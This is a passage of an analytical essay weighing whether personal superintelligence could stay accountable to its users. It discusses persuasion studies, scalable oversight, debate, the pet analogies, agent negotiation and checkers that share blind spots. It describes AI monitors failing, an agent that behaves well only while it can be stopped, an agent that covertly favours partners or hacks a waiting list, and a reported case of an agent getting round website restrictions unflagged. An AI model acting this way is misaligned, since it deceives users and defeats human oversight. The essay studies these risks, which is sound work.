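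Speed explains much of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who were told more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

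When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. But an assistant that talks to its user every day wouldn't need the effect of one conversation to last ten months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and friends or experienced negotiators might be more persuasive than debaters. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, so the experiments don't show that assistants manipulate their users unprompted. The result about speed suggests that requiring an assistant to make its case briefly and slowly might give Marta a fairer chance to disagree.

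### Whether a person improves a stronger system's results

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments comparing human-AI teams with humans and AIs working alone. On average, teams did better than humans alone but worse than whichever partner was better by itself. The shortfall came from cases where the AI was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) when the human was stronger, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. In one example in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

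Those studies mostly predate modern chatbots, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only experiments from 2022 and 2023. So the finding might have applied only to older systems. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again fell short of whichever partner did better alone, by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

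The evidence for the shortfall comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured how well the AI did alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and human checks of their work were small. The experiments also varied a lot, and teams tended to do better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task.

People lose accuracy by relying on AI at the wrong times, seemingly because they can't reliably tell when it is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, where human judgment should matter most. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right but brought no significant gain when it was wrong, and people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People also make the opposite mistake. In a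 study cited by *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did not improve on average.

This counts against using human review to improve answers, but it is weaker evidence about who should set the goals. In experiments of this kind, researchers have to fix a measure of success in advance. Marta's father has to decide whether two more years of life are worth losing the hearing he needs for his string quartet, and no such measure exists for that decision. A person could make a superintelligence's diagnoses worse by interfering and still be the only one entitled to decide what the treatment is for.

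### What billions of users would and wouldn't notice

In Meta's 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people are eventually "using and scrutinizing" personal superintelligence, alignment to individuals will have been solved. He reasons that people won't hand sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust, and won't trust agents that act against their interests.

The argument confuses being trusted with being trustworthy. An agent is trusted if people rely on it, and trustworthy if it would serve them well when they do. The two often go together, because people drop products that obviously let them down. But smokers trusted cigarettes for decades, and researchers had to compare them with non-smokers to establish the harm. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that the same can happen with AI. In one study, users preferred and trusted flattering models more than less flattering ones.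 In another study, of real conversations with Claude, users gave high ratings to exchanges that had pulled their beliefs or actions away from reality.

Mass use would reveal many faults, as Zuckerberg recognizes. Suppose an assistant does something disastrous once in every million days of use. A company that tested it for a thousand days would almost certainly miss the fault, but with a billion daily users it would happen a thousand times a day. If one in a hundred affected users noticed and complained, the supplier would get ten reports a day. No laboratory could match that for faults that users can see, such as a booking on the wrong date or an email to the wrong person.

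It would do much worse with faults that users can't see. If an assistant nudges everyone slightly towards products from its supplier's partners, no user suffers a harm obvious enough to complain about, and once everyone has an assistant there may be no non-users left to compare them with. If it gets Marta's father a trial place by hacking the waiting list, she will be delighted, and the patient who lost the place won't know why. An agent that behaves well while people can still stop it may behave differently once they can't, and a billion people using it without trouble today is no evidence of how it would behave then.

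Zuckerberg's privacy plans make scrutiny harder still. He promises a mode in which even Meta can't see a person's exchanges with her agent. This protects users well against Meta, but it also stops Meta's engineers from noticing a pattern across a million households that no single household could see. Scrutiny would then depend on users' complaints and whatever they agreed to share.

Nobody can find out whether billions of people will trust superintelligent agents until billions of people have them. If that trust proved misplaced, the agents would already be running people's finances. New medicines go through trials before release partly to find problems before many people are exposed to them, although doctors keep learning from patients afterwards.

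### Using AI to check AI

The most promising reply is that Marta doesn't have to do the checking herself. In an approach researchers call scalable oversight, AI does most of the supervising of other AI, which is meant to let oversight improve along with the systems it covers.

In the example of the 5,000 steps, suppose a separate AI reads every step, flags 90% of the harmful ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would send Marta about 54 steps a day, close to the 50 she checked before, and four or five of them would be harmful. The chance that she checks at least one harmful step would rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

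*AutoAnalysis* is a small, real example of using one AI system to check another. Its researchers used OpenAI models to select papers and extract data from them, then had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 audit random samples. Claude agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first stage of selection and 83% at the next, and found no incorrect numbers in 30 papers. But the researchers warn that models from different companies can make similar mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't establish that either is right.

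In another method, called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a judge, often a person, decides who is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found some support for this on subjective questions, but calls the results preliminary and leaves open whether they would hold for much more capable AI. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that debate also has an advantage over ordinary advice, since both sides can produce claims equally fast and neither can overwhelm the other with them. A judge who already favours one side could still decide in its favour.

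This assumes that the checker doesn't share the agent's blind spots. If both learned in training that it is normal to get round a website's restrictions, the checker will pass all five harmful steps, and Marta will be worse off than with random sampling because she will feel safe. Something like this happened in June 2026, when the AI that checked the OpenAI agent's hospital data didn't consistently flag how the agent had obtained it. The checker must also be capable enough to follow the agent's work and willing to report what it finds. But if it is that capable, Marta needs a reason to trust it too, and the same would be true of a third AI brought in to check the second.

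At some point a person has to decide between machines that disagree. If the assistant recommends a kidney drug and the checker flags it as dangerous, Marta can't judge the biochemistry, but she can check which has been right more often in cases with known outcomes. She would choose between two surgeons in roughly the same way. This could work well for treatments that succeed or fail within a few years. It would help her least with an irreversible decision that nobody has faced before.

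## The comparison with dogs and their owners

Some people who doubt Zuckerberg's plan think that a person with a superintelligence would be in the position of a dog on a vet's table. The dog depends on someone who knows far more than it does, and it can't get a second opinion, refuse the operation or leave. Marta also depends on the greater knowledge of her father's surgeon, but she can look for another surgeon if she distrusts this one.

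### A human for every dog

In this comparison, someone tries to help dogs by giving each one its own human. (Some versions call the humans "hosts", meaning owners.) Each human is devoted to one dog and wants it to be happy. The dog eats better, gets longer walks and has its arthritis treated. But the human decides where the dog lives, whether it breeds and when it dies.

As an argument, the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

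1. A human who is devoted to a dog still makes the important decisions in its life.
2. The human makes them because of the gap in ability, and would do so without any selfish motive.
3. A superintelligence would be at least as far ahead of a person as a person is ahead of a dog.
4. So a superintelligence devoted to a person would make the important decisions in that person's life.

According to this version of the argument, users would not be in charge even if Zuckerberg were largely right and everyone got a superintelligence that was on their side.

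The premise about devoted humans is true of real dogs. The law in most countries treats a dog as property, so its owner can sell it, take it abroad or have it neutered. American owners have neutered most of their dogs. Cruelty laws protect dogs, but people have to enforce them. In England, an owner can ask a vet to put down a healthy dog, although the vet may refuse. German law requires a good reason for killing a dog.

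Giving every dog a human is close to what already happens in the United States, which has nearly 90 million pet dogs and almost four times as many people. Most of these dogs live with someone who is fond of them, which has made them much more comfortable but hasn't put any of them in charge.

The other two premises are harder to assess. A person's power over a dog might come from something besides ability, and the gap between people and superintelligence might differ from the gap between dogs and people.

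### People as pets

The idea that people might become pets is much older than Zuckerberg's proposal. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, pictured a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to humans, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who told *Life* magazine in 1970 that once computers took control, people might never regain it and would survive only if the computers tolerated them. With luck, he added, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets".

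In 2015 Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, wondered whether people would end up as gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. A few months later he sounded more cheerful, saying that it might be pleasant to be a pet and have everything taken care of. He joked that he had started feeding his dog steak because he wanted to treat others as he hoped to be treated.

In Minsky's version, the machines have already taken control, and people survive because the machines allow it. Zuckerberg could answer that his plan is meant to prevent this by making sure nobody, including AI, gets that much power. This answer doesn't work against the version in which every dog has its own human, because the human takes over the decisions simply by looking after the dog well.

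### Dogs that steer their owners

The economist Tyler Cowen reversed the comparison in *The canine model of AGI*, a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution. He asked who was already manipulating humans with superintelligent skill, and answered that babies and dogs were. Dogs made people fond of them by being friendly, since people fed and bred the friendly ones and tended to put down the nasty ones. People now buy dogs clothes, toys and advanced surgery.

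In Cowen's comparison, AI is the dog. He expects the chatbots that please people most to spread through recommendations and marketing, and their users to grow fond of them. Eventually, he thinks, companies will sell people things to please their chatbots. The chatbots would love their users a bit too much and the users would spend too much on them, but both would gain. He asks why people who worry about AI so readily assume that humans and machines could not gain from trade.

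Cowen makes a fair point about selection, because companies do drop products that people dislike. But customers select for likeability, and a superintelligence would not need to be honest to be likeable. Dogs can also use their charm only to get what dogs want, such as food and a place on the sofa, while a superintelligence with the same charm could want much more.

Suppose instead that people are the dogs, as in the other versions, and try to steer a superintelligence by winning its affection. In one sense this has worked very well for real dogs, which number an estimated 700 million to a billion, compared with perhaps a quarter of a million wolves. But an individual dog still has no say in the major decisions about its life. It can persuade its owner to share some food, but not to cancel its neutering. Dogs also depended on humans already having a fondness for small, needy creatures, and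 nobody knows whether an AI would have one.

### What carries over from dogs to people

The writer Trevor Klee describes his dog Jasper, who lives in Boston in a world that makes no sense to him. Jasper can't turn on the tap his water comes from or open the container that holds his food. He can't turn a doorknob to go outside, where the cars follow rules he doesn't understand. One of the rooms has a curtain in front of it, and he stands there crying because he has never worked out that he could walk through it.

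Two features of Jasper's life could plausibly carry over to people. One is that he understands much less than Klee, so he can't judge most of what Klee does for him. When Klee takes him to the vet, Jasper can't tell a vaccination from an attack. Marta would be in a similar position if her assistant proposed a treatment based on biology that no human had studied.

The other is dependence. Klee thinks that Jasper has a good life, but finds it sad that Jasper can't help with any part of it. Jasper runs faster than Klee and has better hearing and a better sense of smell, but in a flat in Boston these are only novelties. Becoming cleverer or stronger wouldn't change this, because his surroundings are designed for people. Klee fears that his children could be just as unnecessary in 2095, with machines meeting all their needs, and says he wouldn't want to live in that world.

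People can depend on others without being in a dog's position. Marta can't grow her own food or run a power station, so she relies on strangers for both. But the farmer and the power company want her money, and she can take it elsewhere. The tap's owner needs nothing from Jasper except his company. So the comparison gets stronger as people lose bargaining power, for instance because their work loses its value.

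Unlike dogs, people can also ask for an explanation, write down a rule, notice when somebody breaks it, and organise with others to do something about it. A person who doesn't understand a treatment can still say so and ask for it to be postponed. These abilities alone could leave a person better placed than a dog, even if the gap between a person and a superintelligence were as wide as the gap between a dog and a person.

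### Who bred whom

The most obvious difference is that dogs didn't make humans. A commenter raised this against *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and thought it more likely that some person or institution would use AI to extend its own power. Nobody trained humans to serve dogs, but AI developers choose what a model learns from and which behaviour to reward, so they may be able to train it to serve people.

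Over at least 15,000 years, people turned descendants of wolves into animals that herd sheep, fetch birds and sit on laps. In this respect, AI developers resemble the breeders and the AI resembles the dog. A fairer version of the comparison that casts AI as the owner and people as the dogs would have dogs breeding humans for loyalty to dogs and keeping only the most loyal in every generation.

The reply to the commenter was that people will not "create" a dangerous AI in the sense of specifying its aims. Programmers wrote older software line by line, but developers of modern AI adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well enough on their tests. They influence its aims, but they do not write them down and cannot read them off afterwards.

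Dog breeding shows how selecting for one trait can bring unwanted ones with it. Breeders who wanted French bulldogs with flat faces also got dogs with narrow airways and puppies whose heads are often too big for a normal birth. In a survey by the British Kennel Club, vets had delivered more than 80% of French bulldog litters by caesarean. The breeders were far cleverer than the dogs, who couldn't hide their breathing trouble. Developers selecting for a helpful superintelligence could also get unwanted traits, and they would find it much harder to check for them.

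The comparison is weaker because people design AI, which gives them an influence over a superintelligence's aims that dogs never had over humans. But they may not use this influence well. Even if developers made a superintelligence that cared about people, it would make decisions for people as a devoted owner does for a dog, unless the developers also trained it to leave those decisions to them.

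### Gorillas, babies and dragons

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell drew a comparison with gorillas, which he called the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas' survival now depends on what humans do. People have harmed gorillas mostly by hunting them, clearing forests and spreading disease, with no wish to rule them. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to just over a thousand because people decided to protect them.

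Russell's comparison with gorillas doesn't depend on a devoted owner. It also partly answers the objection about creation, because gorillas' ancestors gave rise to humans, though only by accident. The comparison describes what happens when nobody has attended to the stronger party's aims, so it is a good warning against carelessness but offers little evidence about a superintelligence that people have deliberately trained to serve them.

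Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has since warned of its dangers, offered a more hopeful comparison in August 2025. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and he suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed at night because she cares about it.

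A mother's care for her baby shows that a large gap in ability is compatible with devotion, which pessimists sometimes overlook. But it is too strong to say that the baby controls her. It can get her to feed it, but it has no say in whether it gets vaccinated, which country it grows up in or what its name is. A good mother also expects to hand these decisions over as her child learns to make them. People would never catch up with a superintelligence that kept improving, so a machine with a maternal instinct might treat them as babies forever.

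A Platformer column compares superintelligence to the dragons in *House of the Dragon* and points out that nobody in that story suggested giving every individual a dragon in the name of safety. A dragon is stronger than its rider but no cleverer, and the rider usually chooses where it flies, so the danger comes from what riders would do to one another. The comparison with dogs and their owners raises a different question, which is whether the person who seems to be in control really is.

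### Aligning humans with ants

The comparison with dogs doesn't address what it would be like for the stronger party to obey. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests. He assumes the training worked and the humans want to do as they are told. They must do what the ants would want *by the ants' own concepts*, not what a human would think best for ants. He then writes seven short memoirs in the voices of humans who have lived under different arrangements.

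| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, so they are at a loss when an epidemic kills whole colonies |
| Anything, with satisfaction as their reward for killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to spear them, and some ants get eaten |
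| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Study and give the ants information, but never intervene | They can report where food and predators are, but can't explain infection |
| Act on what they learn, using only actions that ants could recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
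| Anything that leaves sacred things, such as the ant hill, unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories that protect the ants, who can never leave Earth or alter their hills |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council argues over the ants' wishes and decides to send some of them travelling at close to the speed of light |

Most of these arrangements correspond to something AI researchers have proposed. The humans who may only inform the ants are like Bengio's Scientist AI, which Conitzer cites as an example. The anteater farms are an example of a system earning its reward in an unintended way. People could have foreseen the problem in the usual stories about this, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but the ants could not have imagined an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

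If the ants' concepts limit what the humans may do, the humans can't use the knowledge that makes them useful, so there is no antifungal. If the humans may go beyond those concepts, the ants no longer have a real part in the decision. The council tries to avoid this by asking what ants would want if they understood physics. But an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature, and Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer. The council might settle on giving the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but that would be the council's own idea of what is good for ants, and the humans would again be kind owners.

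He admits that ants could never have arranged any of this, and that people and ants both evolved while AI is a human invention. He also leaves out the possibility that people might enhance their own minds. Some readers may think a few of the memoirs describe acceptable outcomes, and he allows that people might settle for one of them. Ants who lived safely on Earth under human protection would miss out on planets they had never heard of.

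Conitzer's argument depends heavily on ants being unable to understand what is happening. He doubts that superintelligence will go only a little further than the best human minds, which would let people follow its reasoning with a lot of effort and help. Humans appeared very recently, so it would be surprising if they were already near the limit of what a mind can do, and after a century they still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics. But he finds it more plausible that language and culture will let people keep extending what they can understand.

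He suggests that many alignment researchers have a more modest system in mind. It might be vastly better than people at engineering but worse in other respects, or it might imitate people very well without understanding much. Such a system could be extremely dangerous, but people could still give it meaningful instructions. The comparison with ants applies only if the gap between people and the system is much larger.

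Even if the gap is very large, people, unlike Conitzer's ants, can state goals in general terms and refer to things they know they don't understand. An ant has no concept of disease, so it can't ask for protection from one. Marta doesn't know how proteins fold, but she can ask for a treatment that keeps her father alive and doesn't damage his hearing, whatever biology it uses. A superintelligence could therefore develop the antifungal and still be doing what someone had asked for.

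But general instructions leave much open to interpretation. If the assistant found a way to keep her father alive that no human had imagined, such as replacing his failing cells one by one with non-biological parts, Marta might not know whether this counted as keeping him alive. Her assistant would have to decide what she would have said if she had understood it, as Conitzer's council does for the ants. This will hardly ever happen with ordinary requests. It will happen most often when superintelligence offers something truly new, which is a large part of Zuckerberg's case for building it.

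Conitzer concludes that aligning a superintelligence well might require solving some of the hardest problems in philosophy. If there are moral facts, for instance, people might feel safer relying on a superintelligence to discover them, but they might dislike what it found. In a footnote, he imagines that the right thing to do turns out to be letting humanity slowly die out and filling the universe with lizards.

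### Whether a well-treated pet is free

Perhaps none of this matters if the owner is kind enough. Many people would say a dog is free if it goes where it likes and eats what it wants, whatever its owner *could* do to it. On this view, which philosophers call negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want.

Philip Pettit, the best-known republican philosopher of freedom today, disagrees. ("Republican" here refers to the republic, not the American party.) According to Sparrow, Pettit holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when it depends only on the will of whoever interferes, and nothing forces them to consider the other's interests as the other sees them.

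This definition separates interference from domination. A police officer who fines Marta for speeding interferes with her but does not dominate her, because the officer has to follow a law that Marta can challenge in court and help to change by voting. Klee, however, dominates Jasper even while letting him run free in the park.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer than others, because none is at another's mercy. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would have good reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. He writes that many women and many employees will recognise what it is like to keep anticipating the wishes of someone who can make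 their lives difficult.

Sparrow concludes that even a friendly AI would be our master, because a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. Only its own wishes would stop it from harming people, so they would depend on its goodwill, and "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He thinks this danger to human freedom is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

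He anticipates several objections. If the AI interfered only for people's own good, it would still be a benevolent dictator. Asking people what they wanted before acting would be better, but citizens whose government listens to them are free only because they can also stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. They couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. Even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone would not satisfy him, because it would still have the power to do so.

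### Power with limits

Sparrow admits that this last case pushes republican ideas to their limits, and his argument is weakest there. Any driver who passes Marta in the street could run her over if he wanted to, but that does not make her his slave. Republicans can explain this by saying that the police and the courts would hold him to account. But suppose developers built a superintelligence that could never come to want to override people. The claim that it would dominate them "if it wanted to" would then carry little weight, because it could never want to.

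Sparrow accepts that an AI whose design made such a wish impossible might leave people free. He doubts that anyone could build one, and wonders whether it would count as an agent. He also worries that if developers fixed its aims permanently, any mistake in them would be permanent too. He is right about AI that is friendly only for now, but these doubts, though serious, are about what developers can build, so a good enough solution to alignment would make a difference to human freedom.

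Enforceable rules might also be enough to prevent domination. Pettit thinks power can be compatible with freedom if people can effectively contest how it is used. Suppose that Marta's assistant could act only within limits she had set, that independent safeguards blocked everything else, and that a court could reverse its decisions. If these safeguards held, the assistant would not dominate her, however clever it was.

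This reply works only if the safeguards hold against something better than people at getting round them. Sparrow assumes they would fail. He calls it "an article of faith" among writers on superintelligence that it could thwart human attempts to limit it, and he accepts their view without arguing for it. Aguirre does argue for it but doesn't prove it. The conclusion that people would be pets can't be more certain than the claim that the safeguards would fail.

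People might consent to a superintelligence running their lives, as owners run their dogs' lives. A patient who accepts a general anaesthetic puts herself entirely in other people's hands without becoming a slave, but she agrees to only one operation and wakes up a few hours later. John Stuart Mill argued that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because that choice gives up every later one. By the same reasoning, a person could let a superintelligence run her life and remain free as long as she could take the decision back and it would comply. Her consent couldn't bind her neighbours, or children who haven't been born yet.

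### Accepting the trade

Some people would accept a loss of freedom for what they got in return. Even Sparrow doesn't rule out that people should sometimes agree to become an AI's pets, though he says they should see the prospect as a threat, not a promise. Marta's father might reasonably care more about being alive in ten years than about whether a machine could in principle overrule him. Someone who judges a life by how well it goes, rather than by who has power over it, could find Wozniak's cheerfulness sensible.

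The lives of dogs offer some support for this. Jasper was born to a stray in a ditch in Mississippi, and would probably have had a harder and shorter life if he had stayed there. Most of the world's dogs live more or less like that, roaming freely and choosing their own mates. Manabi Paul and colleagues followed 364 such pups in India and found that only about one in five survived long enough to breed. Jasper had no say in moving to a flat in Boston, but many people in his position would choose to live there.

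But pets do well only while their owners want them. American shelters took in nearly three million dogs in 2024 and put down more than 300,000. Some were strays, and others had owners who had moved house, run out of money or lost interest. Republican philosophers worry about kind masters partly because the person who depends on the kindness can do nothing to make it last. A well-designed AI might be much more constant than a dog's owner. But people who had accepted the trade would have no remedy if the AI changed or its supplier replaced it with a different model.

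Turning down the trade might not make someone independent either. Free-roaming dogs have no owner, but they live largely on what people throw away, and people caused more than half of the pup deaths that Paul and colleagues recorded. If Marta refused a superintelligence while everyone around her had one, she would still live in a world that other people's machines had arranged.

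## Whether many superintelligences would keep one another in check

If everyone around Marta had a superintelligence, the machines might at least restrain one another. Zuckerberg's plan depends on this, and he argues for it in Meta's 2026 essay with three thought experiments in which superintelligence is dangerous if one party has it but beneficial if everybody does.

Someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when she was in the wrong. Zuckerberg expects that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill or money. Someone with the only cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair the weak points. A business with the only superintelligence would beat all its competitors, but if they all had one, the market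 would be more dynamic than it is today.

The courtroom is his most convincing example, because two equally good lawyers cancel each other out and leave the judge to decide on the facts. But the agents would restrain one another like this only under certain conditions:

- They are about equally capable.
- Defending is at least as easy as attacking.
- They don't all fail at once for the same reason.
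- Each one stays loyal to its user.

A court also has a neutral judge and rules that both sides must follow, whereas a hacker doesn't have to convince anyone. In business, one competitor usually wins, and rivals aren't even supposed to cancel each other out. Customers keep benefiting only if the winner can't shut out new competitors.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

Researchers have begun to test what happens when agents of unequal ability bargain on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees told Claude in interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled over real belongings, and nobody could intervene until trading ended. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting its smallest model,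 Claude Haiku 4.5, instead.

People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. One bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and the same owner. Across all the items that sold more than once, Haiku did worse as both buyer and seller.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in simulated sales. It compared weak models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators tested, using deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline.

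| What the agents traded | Weaker agent buying | Weaker agent selling |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' belongings, average price $20 | Paid about $2.45 more | Got about $2.68 less |
| Simulated electronics, vehicles and property | Paid 1–2% more | Got 7–14% less |

On a $400,000 house, two per cent is $8,000. The weak models in the simulation also made mistakes that a careful person wouldn't. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases. Some buying agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price.

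Anthropic's employees hardly noticed when they had the weaker agent. They rated deals by either model as almost exactly fair. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred what Opus had got them. If they had all chosen by tossing a coin, we would expect about 14. Zuckerberg expects people to abandon agents that serve them badly, but these people would have had little reason to switch. (They were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, so people might pay more attention when buying a house.)

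Clever instructions didn't make up for a weaker model either. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard got no significant benefit. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which agents traded books, the choice of model again affected negotiations more than the instructions did. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the instructions for their agents, and the results varied more than when people bargained with each other directly. This suggests that users can make a difference, so giving everyone the same model might still not give them equal representation.

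These gaps might shrink as models improve. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares models with a theoretically rational bargainer, and finds that more capable models capture more of the possible gain and more reliably avoid contracts that leave them worse off. Once both agents are close to that ideal, extra intelligence brings little, just as a genius can't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses. Haggling over a used bike may be this kind of game, but running a business or breaking into a computer network probably isn't, because there is always another move that nobody has thought of.

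*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but says the problem probably won't be easy to solve. Matching agents by ability would help Marta more at a flea market, where she can choose another seller, than in a dispute with her father's insurer, which she can't replace after he falls ill.

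But even a mediocre agent might leave her better off than she is now, because the insurer already has a legal department and she has nobody. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) points out that widely available agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and fill in forms for people who can't afford an expert. So the experiments don't refute Zuckerberg's claim that spreading AI widely is better than leaving it with a few, but they do count against his assumption that the agents would cancel each other out, especially if some people can afford better agents or more of them.

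### Attack and defence

Altman hoped early on that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as good people, who are the majority, together contain the bad ones. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted him in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a reply to OpenAI's founders.

Whether many superintelligences would keep one another in check depends on how much damage a bad actor can do before anyone stops him. Suppose a billion people have a superintelligence and one in a million of them wants to cause a massacre. If each of those 1,000 people has a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one almost certainly will (99.996%). Everyone else's good intentions help only if their agents can block the attack or repair the harm. In a lawsuit they usually can, because the other side's lawyer can answer every argument and appeal a bad verdict.

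Defenders have some advantages in software. A company can have its AI look for flaws in a program before releasing it, and if someone finds a flaw later, the company can send every user the same patch. Zuckerberg argues that open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its faults. He also says that companies handling recent incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, relied on openly available AI models to patch weaknesses. In the long run, he expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

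He wants leading AI companies to give governments early copies of new models, lend them engineers, and work with the police to identify people who misuse AI. These ideas are sensible and would help most before secure code is everywhere.

But that period could be dangerous. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt hospitals in England, because many computers still didn't have the patch. Superintelligence could write patches within seconds, but a hospital might still hesitate to restart a scanner in the middle of the day, and some old equipment can't be updated at all. Perfect code also wouldn't stop someone from tricking a receptionist into revealing a password. So Zuckerberg is probably right about well-maintained software in the long run, but he can't assume that defenders will be ahead when everyone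 first gets the means to attack.

Biology is much harder for the defender. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing, which a faster designer would not have sped up much. Unlike a software patch, a vaccine also has to be physically given to each person, and the virus spreads by itself in the meantime.

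Zuckerberg approaches biological and chemical risks with "additional humility". He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants AI companies to keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments to restrict the production and distribution of dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. If harmful cases appear, he would adjust the strategy.

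Restricting materials is the best part of this plan, because an attacker needs equipment and supplies as well as knowledge, and inspectors can monitor purchases. Faster approval would also shorten the months-long wait for a vaccine. But waiting for harmful cases is a poor strategy if the first one could kill millions. The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because attackers have so far needed rare expertise, which a superintelligence in every home would supply.

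Alexander answered OpenAI with a parable. Some people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so their physicists invent a bomb that anyone can make from parts of a Model T car engine. If the builder gets any detail wrong, it blows up the whole hemisphere. They post the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed. Alexander was worried about AIs that escape control, and mistakes with AI have so far done far less damage than mistakes with his bomb. But the parable does show that a policy of wide distribution has to avoid giving everyone something with which a single careless or malicious person can bring disaster on the rest.

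Zuckerberg fears that restrictions would lead to centralisation, which is a real drawback, but his own proposals on biology accept some restriction. Controls on laboratory supplies don't require anyone to have a superintelligence, and a company that removes dangerous biological abilities from its model is withholding them from its users. If the model's weights are open, a determined user could try to train some of those abilities back in. In biology, then, he relies mainly on governments and companies, and much less on people's agents checking one another.

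### Checkers that fail together

Many agents would provide many checks only if they made different mistakes. Suppose five AIs examine each plan before an agent may carry it out, and each misses 10% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five miss a given harmful plan is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If they are copies of one model and fail for the same reason, they all miss the same 10%, so five AIs catch no more than one would.

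Real systems would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each of the five checkers still misses 10% of harmful plans overall, but 1% of harmful plans exploit a blind spot that all five share, and the checkers fail independently on the rest.

| How the checkers fail | Plans that all five miss, per million harmful plans |
|---|---|
| Independently | 10 |
| Together on 1% of plans, otherwise independently | About 10,000 |
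| Always together | 100,000 |

If the five checkers share a blind spot that covers only one plan in a hundred, they will miss about a thousand times as many plans as independent checkers would. Adding more checkers would hardly help, since fifty with the same blind spot would still miss about 10,000 plans in a million.

If Meta supplied a billion people with agents based on the same model, those agents might all share the same blind spots. They would have different instructions and different information about their users, which could help them catch some errors. But a trick that fooled one could fool nearly all of them at once, and a faulty update could change them all overnight. Sharp and colleagues find something similar in research on groups of agents, where adding very similar agents brings steeply diminishing returns and a mixed group can outperform a larger but more uniform one.

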